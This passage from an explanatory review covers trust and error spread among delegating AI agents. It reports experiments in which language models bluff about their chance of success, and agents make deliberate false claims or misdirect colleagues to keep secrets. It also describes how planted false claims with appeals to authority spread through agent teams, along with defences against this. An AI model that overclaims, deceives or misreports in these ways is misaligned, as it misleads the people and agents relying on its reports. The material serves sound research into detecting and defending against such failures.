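Once users expect some bluffing, an agent can lose its reputation by failing. Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of success on a hard task, one failure would lose it the next fee, and it puts weight δ on the present fee and 1 − δ on the next one. If each fee is c, a bluff gains δc and has an 85% chance of losing (1 − δ)c. Bluffing is worthwhile if δ > 0.85(1 − δ), or δ above about 0.46. A more patient agent, with a lower δ, bluffs only some of the time. But an agent whose reputation is strong enough to survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however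 patient it is. In this model, more trust can therefore lead to more bluffing.

Claims end up carrying no information in Mittal's lemons model, but in the Confidence Game, reputation and honest agents can keep reports partly informative. Neither applies to a contract that pays only for correct results.

### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the strategic agent. They told the model its true chance of success, which was 85% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones, so it could not overclaim through ignorance. Across about 4,000 trials, it reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones.

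The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that its report need not be true, and that it should maximise its fees. The 56% therefore shows how a model behaves under such instructions, and is weak evidence of how often it would bluff without them. The rate also depended on the wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. The main results use the version that produced the least bluffing.

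The researchers also tested the model on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chance of being right. They asked for its confidence once in a plain prompt and once inside the game. The game raised its average confidence from 82% to 86%, while accuracy fell from 73% to 67% for reasons the study could not identify. Overconfidence nearly doubled, from 10 to 19 percentage points. The model's confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the gap in average confidence between them shrank from 29 points to 14.

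Arghal and colleagues estimate that bluffing at the measured rates would cost a trusting user 68% of the gains from delegation. Those gains are the difference between having an honest agent and having no agent at all. The earlier values (r = 10, e = 6, c = 2) show how the loss can become so large. Delegating an easy task leaves the user 2.5 better off than doing it herself, and delegating a hard one leaves her 4.5 worse off. If half the tasks are easy, an honest agent is worth 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 per task. An agent that bluffs on 56% of the hard tasks costs her

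0.5 × 0.56 × 4.5 = 1.26,

which wipes out the whole gain.

A more sceptical user would do little better. With that much bluffing, an agent that reports a high chance of success succeeds about 60% of the time, which is right at her threshold, so she might as well ignore the report. Arghal and colleagues estimate that 71% of the loss arises because the report no longer contains the information the user needs, and 29% comes from believing the agent's report.

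The 68% is an average over settings in which 10% to 90% of agents are honest. It also assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, which the experiment did not measure. If all agents were strategic, the loss would range from 36% of the gains if all were highly capable to 562% if none were. A user who lost more than 100% of the gains would be better off without the agents.

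### From a human user to an agent that delegates

The game describes a human user, but the experiment replaced her with a formula that updates beliefs perfectly. Applying the results to agents that hire other agents is an inference, and some of the differences between the two settings matter.

If a calling agent would get the task right only 80% of the time by itself, its threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. It should then accept high reports that are right only 60% of the time, because doing the task itself would be worth less. But 40% of the results it accepted would be wrong, and other agents might build on those errors.

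The user in the game also learns whether each delegated task succeeded. The contract planner would not, because the summary looks fine whether or not the task succeeded. Without that feedback, a failure does not damage the provider's reputation, and the provider loses nothing by bluffing. The game may therefore assume that agent callers get more feedback than they do.

However, this applies only if a provider gains from being hired. A worker agent inside one company's coding tool normally earns no fee, but its operator could create a similar incentive by training or instructing it to win work.

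### False claims about who suits a task

Agents may misstate suitability for reasons other than a fee. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), personal AI agents divided up work on behalf of employees in a simulated company. Two data scientists had to split two tasks. One meant working with a colleague both privately wanted to avoid because of past harassment, and the other was a review both were badly prepared for. Their agents could read this in private messages but had instructions not to reveal anything said in confidence, while another agent kept asking for concrete reasons.

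The main results cover seven open-weight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families. Of 140 agents, 135 tried to get the review. Of these, 41 made false claims, typically about scheduling or how well their employee suited the task. Another 66 misdirected their colleagues by presenting some true consideration as the real reason. In total, 107 of the 135 (79%) were deceptive, though nobody had told them to be. The other 28 mostly refused to explain.

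Two closed models made fewer false claims (4 of 20 agents for Claude Opus 5 and 2 of 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol), but the ranking depended on the situation. In a variant that offered a ready-made scheduling excuse, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 8 of 10 runs.

The agents appear to have made false claims mainly to serve their employee's wishes and keep a secret. When they had no instruction about confidentiality, 21% of the 140 agents made false claims, compared with 29% in the main experiment. Half of the 41 agents that made false claims in the main experiment had noted in their reasoning that the claim was untrue or that they could not verify it, and most of those then found reasons to dismiss the objection. In a test with the strictest confidentiality instruction, adding an order never to lie did not reduce false claims, which stayed at around 30 per 100 agents.

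Taraz and colleagues warn that these rates come from a single scenario and may not hold elsewhere. The agents were also vouching for their employees' skills, whereas a provider usually vouches for its own. Still, the experiment suggests that a provider could exaggerate its fitness for a task because doing so serves its operator's private interests, even if no one pays or orders it to deceive. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid allocation of the work, so the study offers little evidence about how badly the wrong person would have done the job.

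### Agora's calibrated bids

Since providers' raw estimates are unreliable, a caller can correct them before using them. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built a system that does this. A planner splits a question into steps, and each candidate model states its confidence for each step. Agora groups similar tasks and adjusts the stated confidence using the results of earlier tasks with known answers. It then computes a bid,

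p^γ − β × cost,

where p is the adjusted confidence, γ makes the bid less sensitive to small differences between high values, and β sets how much cost matters. The highest bid wins the step. In the main tests β was so small that cost served only to break ties.

The adjustment greatly improved calibration for some models. Grok 4.1's average error, for example, fell from 0.222 to 0.023. Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect on final answers, which few studies of self-reported confidence do. The table gives the percentage of correct results on five benchmarks, two of them involving images:

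| Benchmark | Single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

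The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks when it used raw confidence, but better on all five when it used calibrated confidence, although the gain on SciCode was tiny and AIME has only 30 problems. Not all of the improvement came from the auction. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the questions into steps raised the score to 70.0% without an auction. The final score of 71.9% also depended on giving the system correct answers during the test, and without that feedback it was 70.7%.

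### Bidders that gain from winning

Agora's models earned nothing by winning, and the prompt only asked how confident they were. Its calibration would probably change if bidders were paid. The fixed part of the adjustment relies on a stated 90% corresponding to the same success rate as it did in the past. A bidder paid for winning could learn which number gives the highest adjusted value and state it every time.

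Agora can also update its adjustment as results come in, which would limit this. Suppose a provider has an 85% chance of success on half its tasks and a 15% chance on the rest, but always claims certainty. If the caller gave it enough tasks of both kinds, the updates would lower its adjusted confidence to about 50%. That figure would be well calibrated but the same for every task, so a caller with a 60% threshold would stop using the provider, even for the tasks it does well. The drop in discrimination that Arghal and colleagues measured on mathematics questions suggests a similar problem, because no later adjustment can recover information that the reports have lost.

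The updates also require someone to determine which results were correct. When no reliable feedback is available, as would be the case for the clause summary, Agora uses its fixed adjustment instead.

Changing how providers are paid does more to remove the reason to exaggerate. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) show that paying only for success is not enough if the job goes to whoever claims the highest probability of success. When attempts cost nothing, every provider will claim certainty because it loses nothing by failing. Their solution is to charge the chosen provider if it fails.

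In their example, a completed task is worth 210 to the caller, and three providers report their costs and chances of success:

| Provider | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 0.5 × 210 − 30 = 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 210 − 100 = 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 0.9 × 210 − 60 = 129 |

Provider 3 wins. The best alternative was worth 110, so provider 3 receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. After its own costs, it expects to earn 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19.

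If provider 1 falsely claims to be certain of success, its apparent value rises to 180 and it wins. The best alternative is now worth 129, so provider 1 receives 81 if it succeeds and pays 129 if it fails. Its true chance of success is still 50%, so its expected profit is 0.5 × 81 − 0.5 × 129 − 30 = −54. Porter and colleagues prove that under this rule no provider can do better than by reporting its true cost and chance of success.

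The proof assumes that providers care only about their average earnings. *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (2015) shows that truthful reporting under a related payment rule depends on this assumption, so a provider that fears large losses might misreport. Providers must also be able to pay when they fail, and a small newcomer may not have the money.

Language models respond unevenly to rules that make honesty the best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports almost perfect truth-telling under such a rule, and frequent misreporting under one that rewarded misreporting. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two models faced the same auction, in which bidding one's true value was the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value in all 30 trials, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, though its bids were usually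 close. These errors did little harm, since every auction still had an efficient outcome.

Even a perfect payment rule does not prevent honest overconfidence. A provider that sincerely overestimates its chance of success will still win jobs and lose money when it fails. Its losses may eventually force it out of the market or lead its operator to correct its estimates, but callers receive bad work in the meantime.

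A caller could also ask other agents about the provider. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) proposes ways to combine several agents' estimates of a provider's chance of success. Combining estimates helps most when the agents make different mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models from different companies to predict, before the work began, whether an attempt would succeed. In 87% of cases all three made the same prediction, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

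## How one false statement spreads through a team of agents

Once a caller has accepted a bad result, the damage depends on whether the other agents reject the false statement, repeat it, or build on it without repeating it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in teams of agents, measured how many agents took it up, and described the spread with an epidemic model. Because the claim starts inside the team, their experiments measure how an error spreads, but not how often a misreported skill introduces one.

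### A model of adoption

An agent adopts a false claim when its output asserts the claim or relies on it. Mentioning the claim to reject it does not count. The procurement agent that ordered materials for 105,000 units had adopted the forecasting agent's error, even if its orders never repeated the number.

In the model, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. Two rates determine how it changes. The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether because it forgets, notices the mistake or checks the facts. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier sections.)

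An agent holds the claim in the next round if it already held it and kept it, or if it did not hold it and picked it up from at least one agent whose messages it reads:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))].

The product ∏ runs over every agent j that agent i reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on.

Suppose three agents all read one another, and only agent A holds the claim at the start. Let β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to a team of five agents that all read one another. After one round, A still holds the claim with probability 0.975, and B and C have each picked it up with probability 0.37. In the second round, B can get it from either A or C. The chance that neither passes it on is (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37) ≈ 0.552, so B's probability becomes

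0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × (1 − 0.552) ≈ 0.643.

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Average adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.957 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.75 |

### The growth condition

While adoption is still low, the rule becomes simpler. Nearly every agent is still free of the claim, so 1 − s_i is close to 1, and the chance of picking it up from at least one agent is close to the sum of the separate chances. Let A be the communication matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j, and a 0 otherwise. For all agents together, the rule is then roughly

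s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves values unchanged.

Each round multiplies the adoption probabilities by the same matrix. In the long run, the matrix's largest eigenvalue sets the growth rate. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a pattern of values without changing its shape.) If ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A, adoption grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. It therefore rises when

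βρ(A) > δ.

*Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015) gives the same growth factor for a disease in a fixed network.

When every agent reads the same number of others, ρ(A) equals that number. In the three-agent example it is 2, so the growth factor is 0.975 + 0.37 × 2 = 1.715, which matches the first-round rise from 0.33 to 0.57. Growth then slows because fewer agents are left to pick up the claim. To prevent early growth, these agents would have to drop the claim at a rate of more than 74% per round. In the five-agent version, βρ(A) is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, so the claim would spread at first even if agents always dropped it after one round. Preventing that would require a lower β or fewer links.

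Cutting links does not always help, though. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that extra links make a false statement's early growth more likely if each link carries a fixed amount of influence. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, the number of links does not affect the threshold for that growth. Cutting links also leaves agents with fewer second opinions. In the same model, an agent whose sources are each right 65% of the time needs to hear from 16 others before a majority vote is right 90% of the time.

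### A one-way chain

In a chain of five agents where each agent reads only the one before it, a claim can move forward at most four times and never returns, so ρ(A) is zero. The growth condition therefore predicts no growth for any positive δ. This is puzzling because the chain that Xie and colleagues tested reached 92% adoption, with a fitted β of 0.92 and δ of 0.005.

The paper's appendix defines the chain with only four links, all forward, so hidden return links don't explain this. A separate version that adds return links at random reached only 82%.

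An error can travel far along a chain of agents without multiplying. If only the first agent holds the claim at the start, the update rule with the fitted values gives average adoption of 0.20, rising to 0.38, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.93 over the next four rounds. Adoption rises by about the same amount each round because one more agent picks up the claim, and it stops rising at the end of the chain. The claim would eventually die out because the first agent has nobody to pick it up from again. But the first agent's probability of holding the claim would take about 138 rounds to fall to one half, and the experiment lasted five rounds.

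*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains epidemic growth by counting the paths along which an infection can travel. In the chain, the first agent has four paths, one to each later agent. In a team of five agents that all read one another, each agent has 4 one-step paths, 16 two-step paths and 64 three-step paths, because a claim can return to agents it has already reached.

One-way links prevent this only if they form no loops. In *Epidemic threshold in directed networks*, Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013) found that replacing a random network's two-way links with one-way links lowered its largest eigenvalue by only about 1. In one of their networks, with 1,000 members, that would be a drop from about 15 to 14.

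The growth condition is therefore a poor test of safety for a delegation chain like the one in the contract review. If each agent acts once and passes an error on with probability 0.92, the error survives four handovers with probability 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72. One surviving error is enough to spoil the final review, even though the number of errors has not grown. The condition is more relevant to agents that share a conversation for many rounds.

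### What the fitted rates measure

The rates above come from a test in which the "claim" was a random codeword. An agent counted as having adopted it if the exact codeword appeared in its output. A β of 0.92 therefore measures how reliably agents copied text, which may differ a lot from how readily they believe a false statement.

The model's close match to these tests is also weak evidence for it. Xie and colleagues fitted two rates to four points on each curve. They started the model with every agent equally likely to hold the codeword, although they had planted it in one place. The model was typically off by about 3 to 7 percentage points in these tests, and by about 17 points when they fitted it to the spread of actual false claims in six agent frameworks.

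Claims change as agents retell them. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims through chains of five agents running small models, with each agent summarising the previous one's text. When all five agents used the same model, 63% of the claims arrived with their meaning unchanged and another 15% arrived with added details. Fewer claims survived when the agents used five different models, with 31% unchanged in meaning and 29% with added details. Most of the others lost part of their meaning or turned into a contradiction of the original.

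A chain of agents can also reduce unsupported content. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), a score for such content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, although factual accuracy dropped slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Each agent saw the original request as well as the earlier answers, so it could revise the work. But an agent in a delegation chain may see only its own part of the job.

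### Spread in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in teams built with six popular software frameworks for connecting agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arranged the agents in a chain, CrewAI and LangGraph placed a coordinator at the centre, and AutoGen and CAMEL used a shared conversation.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the false claim by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, adoption averaged 89%. In the shared conversations, the claim reached nearly every agent within three steps. The teams included reviewers or quality checkers, but they did not reliably stop it.

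These figures are less alarming than they look. The researchers put the notice in the first agent's own instructions, which an agent should normally follow, so the first adoption is unsurprising. The other agents then heard about the move from a teammate and may have had no reason to doubt it. The experiment shows that a team can spread a plausible claim very efficiently, but it provides much less evidence that agents would accept a claim they had reason to reject.

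### Hubs and leaves

A hub is an agent whose output reaches many others, such as an orchestrator. A leaf is a worker that communicates only with the hub. The two frameworks with a central coordinator let Xie and colleagues compare the same kind of error in both positions:

| Framework | Error starts at the hub | Error starts at a leaf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
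| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |

The epidemic model predicts that an error is more dangerous at the hub than at a worker, but it does not predict a gap this large. For a hub with three workers, the early growth from an error at the hub should be √3, or about 1.7, times the growth from an error at a worker. The model uses the same β for every link, so a worker's error should usually reach the hub after a short delay and then spread from there.

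Coordinators may believe workers less readily than workers believe coordinators. Some workers may also never have stated the error. If the percentages are shares of agents, one affected agent in a team of four would make 25%, so in many of the leaf runs even the worker did not adopt the claim, perhaps because the coordinator did not call on it.

These results are somewhat reassuring, because a provider with a misreported skill is usually a leaf. But the planted claim was a stray notice that the hub had no particular reason to use, whereas the contract planner asks for the clause summary in order to put it in the review. Once it does, the error is at the hub and reaches everyone who reads the review.

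Position also matters in teams without a coordinator. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three honest agents a false passage and let the group debate. When the misinformed agent spoke last, agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. It was no more persuasive than other dissenters, but had more influence because it disagreed with its peers more often.

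### The cost of late correction

An error takes more work to remove as agents build on it. To measure this, Xie and colleagues counted the rounds of false material that had accumulated before someone intervened. The average was 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

This count rises almost by definition, because waiting gives agents more time to produce bad work. It is a fair measure of how much work someone may have to redo, but it does not show that agents are harder to persuade late in a project.

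Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, tested persistence more directly. In groups of six, one agent promoted a claim about something that does not exist. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and searched a simulated web on which they could also publish articles. When asked alone, the ten models accepted at most 9% of such claims. After ten rounds in a group, acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and who could talk to whom. It averaged 40% for Claude Opus 5 and 50% for GPT-5.5.

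Removing the agent that promoted the claim barely helped. When it was removed halfway through tests with two small models, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. The articles and memories were still there, and the simulated web had started with nothing about the invented subject that could contradict them.

Explicit corrections worked better. Publishing articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance from 84% to 57%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 28%. A caller that discovers a false result should therefore replace the provider and notify everyone who received the result. Even then, some agents may keep relying on the error, as the AI Village agents did with the invented contact list.

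False testimony can also spread more readily than the true testimony that would correct it. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested groups that included a deceptive agent. Of the agents that held only true testimony after the first round, 83% had picked up the false testimony by the second. Of those that held only the false testimony, 38% had picked up the true testimony.

### Plain claims and claims with signs of authority

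In another set of experiments, Xie and colleagues put the false claim in an ordinary message instead of an agent's instructions. They compared a plain statement of the claim with two versions that gave agents a reason to trust it, one by appealing to authority and the other by presenting it as a security matter. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the claim ended up in the team's final product, with the range across three sets of tasks:

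| Framework | Plain claim | Appeal to authority | Security matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | up to 3% | 85–97% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | 5–47% | 98–100% | 77–97% |
| AutoGen | up to 5% | 95–100% | 98–100% |
| CAMEL | up to 5% | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | up to 3% | 32–52% | 33–47% |
| LangGraph | up to 12% | 100% | 98–100% |

The plain claim mostly failed to spread, except in MetaGPT's mathematics tasks, where it reached 47% of the final products. This result qualifies the first experiment by showing that agents do not accept everything they read in a message. The same claim with signs of authority nearly always spread in five of the six frameworks.

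The growth condition does not account for these differences. LangChain's chain has no loops, so ρ(A) is zero, yet the framework was highly vulnerable. For CrewAI, the most resistant framework, the fitted rates give βρ(A) ≈ 0.38, far above its δ of 0.02. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

A provider's honest mistake probably falls somewhere between the plain and the authoritative claim. It makes no deliberate appeal to authority, but it answers a question the caller asked, so it looks less out of place than an unprompted message. An impressive agent card or a high stated confidence might add authority. No one appears to have tested this last effect in a working team, but a small experiment by Niu and colleagues shows how it could work.

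In one experiment, six copies of grok-4.3 answered invented questions with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and could receive a false report from a colleague with a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the agents trusted the source with the higher stated reliability, and said they were unsure when the two were equal. Adding links between agents exposed more of them to the false report, but one third of those exposed accepted it regardless of the number of links.

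The agents were consistent partly because the experiment gave them little to go on except the stated numbers. But their consistency makes the effect of overclaiming easy to calculate. If the false report had stated a reliability of 0.95, an agent following the same rule would have accepted it whichever of the six private sources it had. The share of agents accepting the report would have risen from one third to all of them, even though the report was no better.

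Persuasive writing seems to matter less. Becker and colleagues gave single agents false passages in eight styles, including rumour, propaganda and clickbait, and no style changed the odds of a wrong answer by more than about a third. The passages entered the agent's prompt as extra information for the task, so they already carried some authority whatever their style. That may explain why framing mattered so much more for the messages Xie and colleagues used.

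### Tracking where each claim came from

Xie and colleagues propose a defence that checks messages as they pass between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims and their sources. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite.

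Many claims are neither supported nor contradicted. The lightest setting forwards these with a warning label, while the strictest checks them all against outside evidence. A middle setting checks only those from hubs, where a mistake would reach the most agents.

The researchers compared the three settings with self-review, in which each agent checks its own message, and with two existing defences: AGrail, which blocks whole messages that look unsafe, and another that restricts which agent can act next. The table gives averages over three frameworks and all three versions of the false claim. A result counts as usable only if it is also free of the claim. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and they largely determine the cost.

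| Defence | Free of the false claim | Usable result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, lightest | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, middle | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strictest | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Restricted routing | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

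The lightest setting seems to offer the best tradeoff, since the strictest used 2.7 times as many tokens to raise the share of usable results by five percentage points. The two existing defences stopped many false claims but usually left no usable result. Self-review failed almost completely against claims with signs of authority, presumably because the agent that had adopted the claim found nothing wrong with it.

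Protection was weaker than average in some cases. In LangGraph, when the claim came with an appeal to authority, the lightest setting kept only 58% of final products free of it, compared with 85% for the strictest. When the claim was presented as a security matter, all three settings kept 77% of final products free of it.

Keeping a record does little unless the defence also acts on it. When the defence could not block or return claims, its strictest setting kept 3% of final products free of the error, about the same as no defence (2%), while using nearly five times as many tokens. Cao and Dou's results are consistent with this. When their agents passed on each claim with its source and a note that it lacked support, about 96% of claims kept their original meaning through all five agents. This makes an unsupported claim easier to trace, but because their system does not verify or block claims,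 the claim is also more likely to reach the last agent with its meaning unchanged.

The timing of an intervention also matters. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the final vote, but this never improved accuracy because the other agents had already stated their answers. A one-sentence warning at the start that the extra information might be unreliable helped more. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points under voting, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Yu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from a reminder to think independently, which lowered acceptance from 84% to 80%.

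Claim tracking also depends on accurate checks. In a test on a small set of examples, the small model that Xie and colleagues used to compare claims was wrong about one in five of the claims it marked as supported. If a false claim enters the confirmed record, later restatements can pass without further checks, and true claims that contradict it may go back to their senders.

The strictest setting checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built. For the clause summary, the only real evidence is the contract, so the strictest setting would have to repeat much of the summariser's work. The lightest setting would probably forward the summary's claims with a warning label.

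## Benchmarks of multi-agent failure

Xie and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, so their experiments cannot show how often agents make mistakes on their own, or what kinds. Several benchmarks fill part of that gap. All of them begin after the agents have received their roles, so they measure how bad work gets through a team but not how a false agent card gets a provider hired.

### Fourteen types of failure

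Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built MAST, the best-known classification of multi-agent failures, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They collected more than 1,600 traces, or full records of a team's run, from seven software frameworks, using models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families. Teams failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, depending on the framework, according to a summary by Meiklejohn (2026) in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the failure rates are out of date, but later studies still use the categories.

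Without starting from fixed categories, six experts sorted the failures they found in about 150 traces into 14 types, which fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the work. Annotators who applied the definitions separately agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model, whose labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, then labelled most of the remaining traces.

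Five of the types bear on whether agents can rely on one another's work:

| Type of failure | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | verification | 9.1% |
| Missing or incomplete verification | verification | 8.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | misalignment | 6.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | misalignment | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | misalignment | 0.85% |

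The shares of the 14 types add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of labelled failures, not of runs. Poor checking accounts for about 17% of failures and ignoring another agent for only 2%, which suggests that these teams more often trusted too much than too little. But MAST has no type for accepting another agent's false statement. Such cases usually fall under verification, along with failures to test the team's own final product. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a case from a forecasting experiment, in which the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

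Work with newer models has raised doubts about what some of the labels mean. Repeating a step is the most common failure type in MAST, at 15.7%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the categories to Gemini 3 Flash and found repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so repetition may often be a normal part of exploring a problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 labels, lists sycophancy and poor information sharing among the rarest. Sycophancy may be undercounted, however, because an agent that silently goes along with another agent may leave nothing in the trace to label.

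### Five structures and 260 configurations

MAST describes failures but does not compare teams with a single agent doing the same job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) makes that comparison for five structures. The researchers tested nine models on six benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations, all with the same budget of reasoning tokens.

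| Structure | How it works | Average success | Errors relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | one agent does everything | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | three agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | three agents debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | an orchestrator directs three agents and reviews their work | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
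| Hybrid | an orchestrator, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, independent teams cut success from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Crafting an item takes a few steps in strict order, so a team uses most of its budget dividing up work that one agent could do alone.

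The most robust result is that teams of agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will exceed that threshold on more of today's tasks.

Kim and colleagues also ran three newer models on one of the benchmarks, a set of web research tasks. When agents worked independently, success fell from 45% to 35% for GPT-5.2, as the earlier results would predict, but rose slightly for Gemini 3 Pro (from 36% to 40%) and Gemini 3 Flash (from 34% to 36%). With all three models, centralised teams did better than a single agent. The effect of working without checks may therefore depend on the model as well as the team's structure.

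### What the amplification factors measure

The figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams cannot be multiples of a single agent's failure count. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so a team that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures.

The paper defines two separate measures. The outcome-level factor compares failure rates:

(1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate).

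For independent agents, the average success rates give a failure ratio of 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18, or 18% more failures. Kim and colleagues put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give a slightly lower range of 0.98 to 1.18, perhaps because the average of the ratios across benchmarks differs from the ratio of the averages.

The trace-level factor, which produces the 17.2 and the 4.4, is meant to capture how much extra work coordination failures between agents create. Kim and colleagues estimated it by analysing the tokens in execution traces, but gave no explicit formula. They used one value per structure for all six benchmarks.

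The factor of 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the paper's count of error types puts their coordination failures at 0%. They took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so the factor cannot mean 17 times as much total work.

The factor also predicts results poorly. It had no significant effect in the study's regression, which controlled for the structures' other features, and Kim and colleagues attribute the differences in performance more to efficiency and overhead than to the spread of errors. Debating teams have a worse trace-level factor than centralised ones (7.8 against 4.4) but a marginally better success rate. The outcome-level figure is the relevant one for a caller that wants to know how many more wrong answers to expect.

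### Checking by a coordinator

Kim and colleagues found that teams in which agents or an orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where answers are numbers that are easy to compare. Independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams were best at preventing omissions, leaving out needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. They reduced numerical errors less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%.

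Yet centralised teams completed no more tasks than single agents. They took nearly four times as many turns within the same token budget, which left fewer tokens for the work. A caller that can add checks without taking resources from its providers might do better than these results suggest.

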